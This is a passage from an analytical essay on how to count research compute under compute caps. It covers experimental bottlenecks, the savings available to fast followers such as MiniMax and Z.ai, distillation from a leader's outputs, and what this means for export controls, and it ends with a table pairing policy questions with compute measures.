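The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's later estimate implies that OpenAI spent around nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final runs. As with lineage totals, a constant error would cancel out in both estimates, but a ratio that changed over the decade could have badly distorted the second.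 Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results, or at least ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of each.

The question was still open in October 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) names experimental compute as a possible bottleneck but leaves it out of its model.

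Cunningham and colleagues also give an extreme example of how a cap could limit the benefit of existing algorithms:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp cutoff, but if the largest gains depend on scale, counting how many innovations pass a cap will understate the cap's effect on capabilities.

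### What a follower has to spend

Most developers don't discover most of the methods they use. A laboratory that learns from a competitor which ideas work can skip much of the search, so the best estimate of the compute it will need is the compute required to redo the work today, not the innovation's own compute or its lineage total.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples of fast followers. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

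If followers can skip exploration, final training runs should make up a larger share of their research and development spending. Denain and Wu checked this in the three companies they studied. MiniMax fits the prediction, with a share more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. If following explained the whole difference in shares, MiniMax would have spent 58% less than OpenAI on research and development for final runs of the same cost, and Z.ai 22% less. Excluding MiniMax's video models reduces its apparent saving to 21%, though this overcorrects.

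The saving might be limited. Epoch AI notes that both Chinese companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A follower has to work out which details matter, and may need to start a new training run that takes months, during which the leader moves on. Ideas also flow in both directions, so copying doesn't necessarily narrow the gap.

Followers can also train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI guesses that a model with broad abilities could then need several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. According to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If so, a lineage count would treat Claude's training as an inherited artefact of MiniMax's models. For MiniMax's own budget, only the compute used to obtain and use the outputs matters.

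This gives some support to Barnett's inference about export controls. Laboratories in a rival state can read about the ancestors of a published method, and they need even less compute to adopt the method than to discover it. A high lineage total is therefore no evidence that export controls will work. The inference is weaker for methods that companies keep secret and for research that needs experiments near the frontier. It also concerns only the pace of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI thinks a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't match their best models, however efficiently it works. Export controls could therefore hold back a country's models even if they did little to slow its research into methods.

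| Question | Figure to use | Treatment of earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| Would a cap have prevented this innovation? | The largest single project it needed | Check each necessary ancestor against the cap, without adding them |
| Can a company do its planned research under an annual cap? | The company's total compute for the year | Leave out other laboratories' work and earlier years |
| What will a cap starting today do to new methods? | Compute required for the new work | Free if published; add artefacts that researchers cannot obtain |
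| How fast will algorithms improve? | Current research compute and labour | Already part of the stock of knowledge |
| What will it cost a follower to catch up? | Cost of redoing the work today | Free if the follower can learn it; add missing artefacts |
| How much compute lay behind one innovation? | Lineage total with full inclusion | Add every ancestor once |
| How did total research compute compare with total benefits? | Equal sharing, or the sum of own compute | Count each project once across the whole catalogue |
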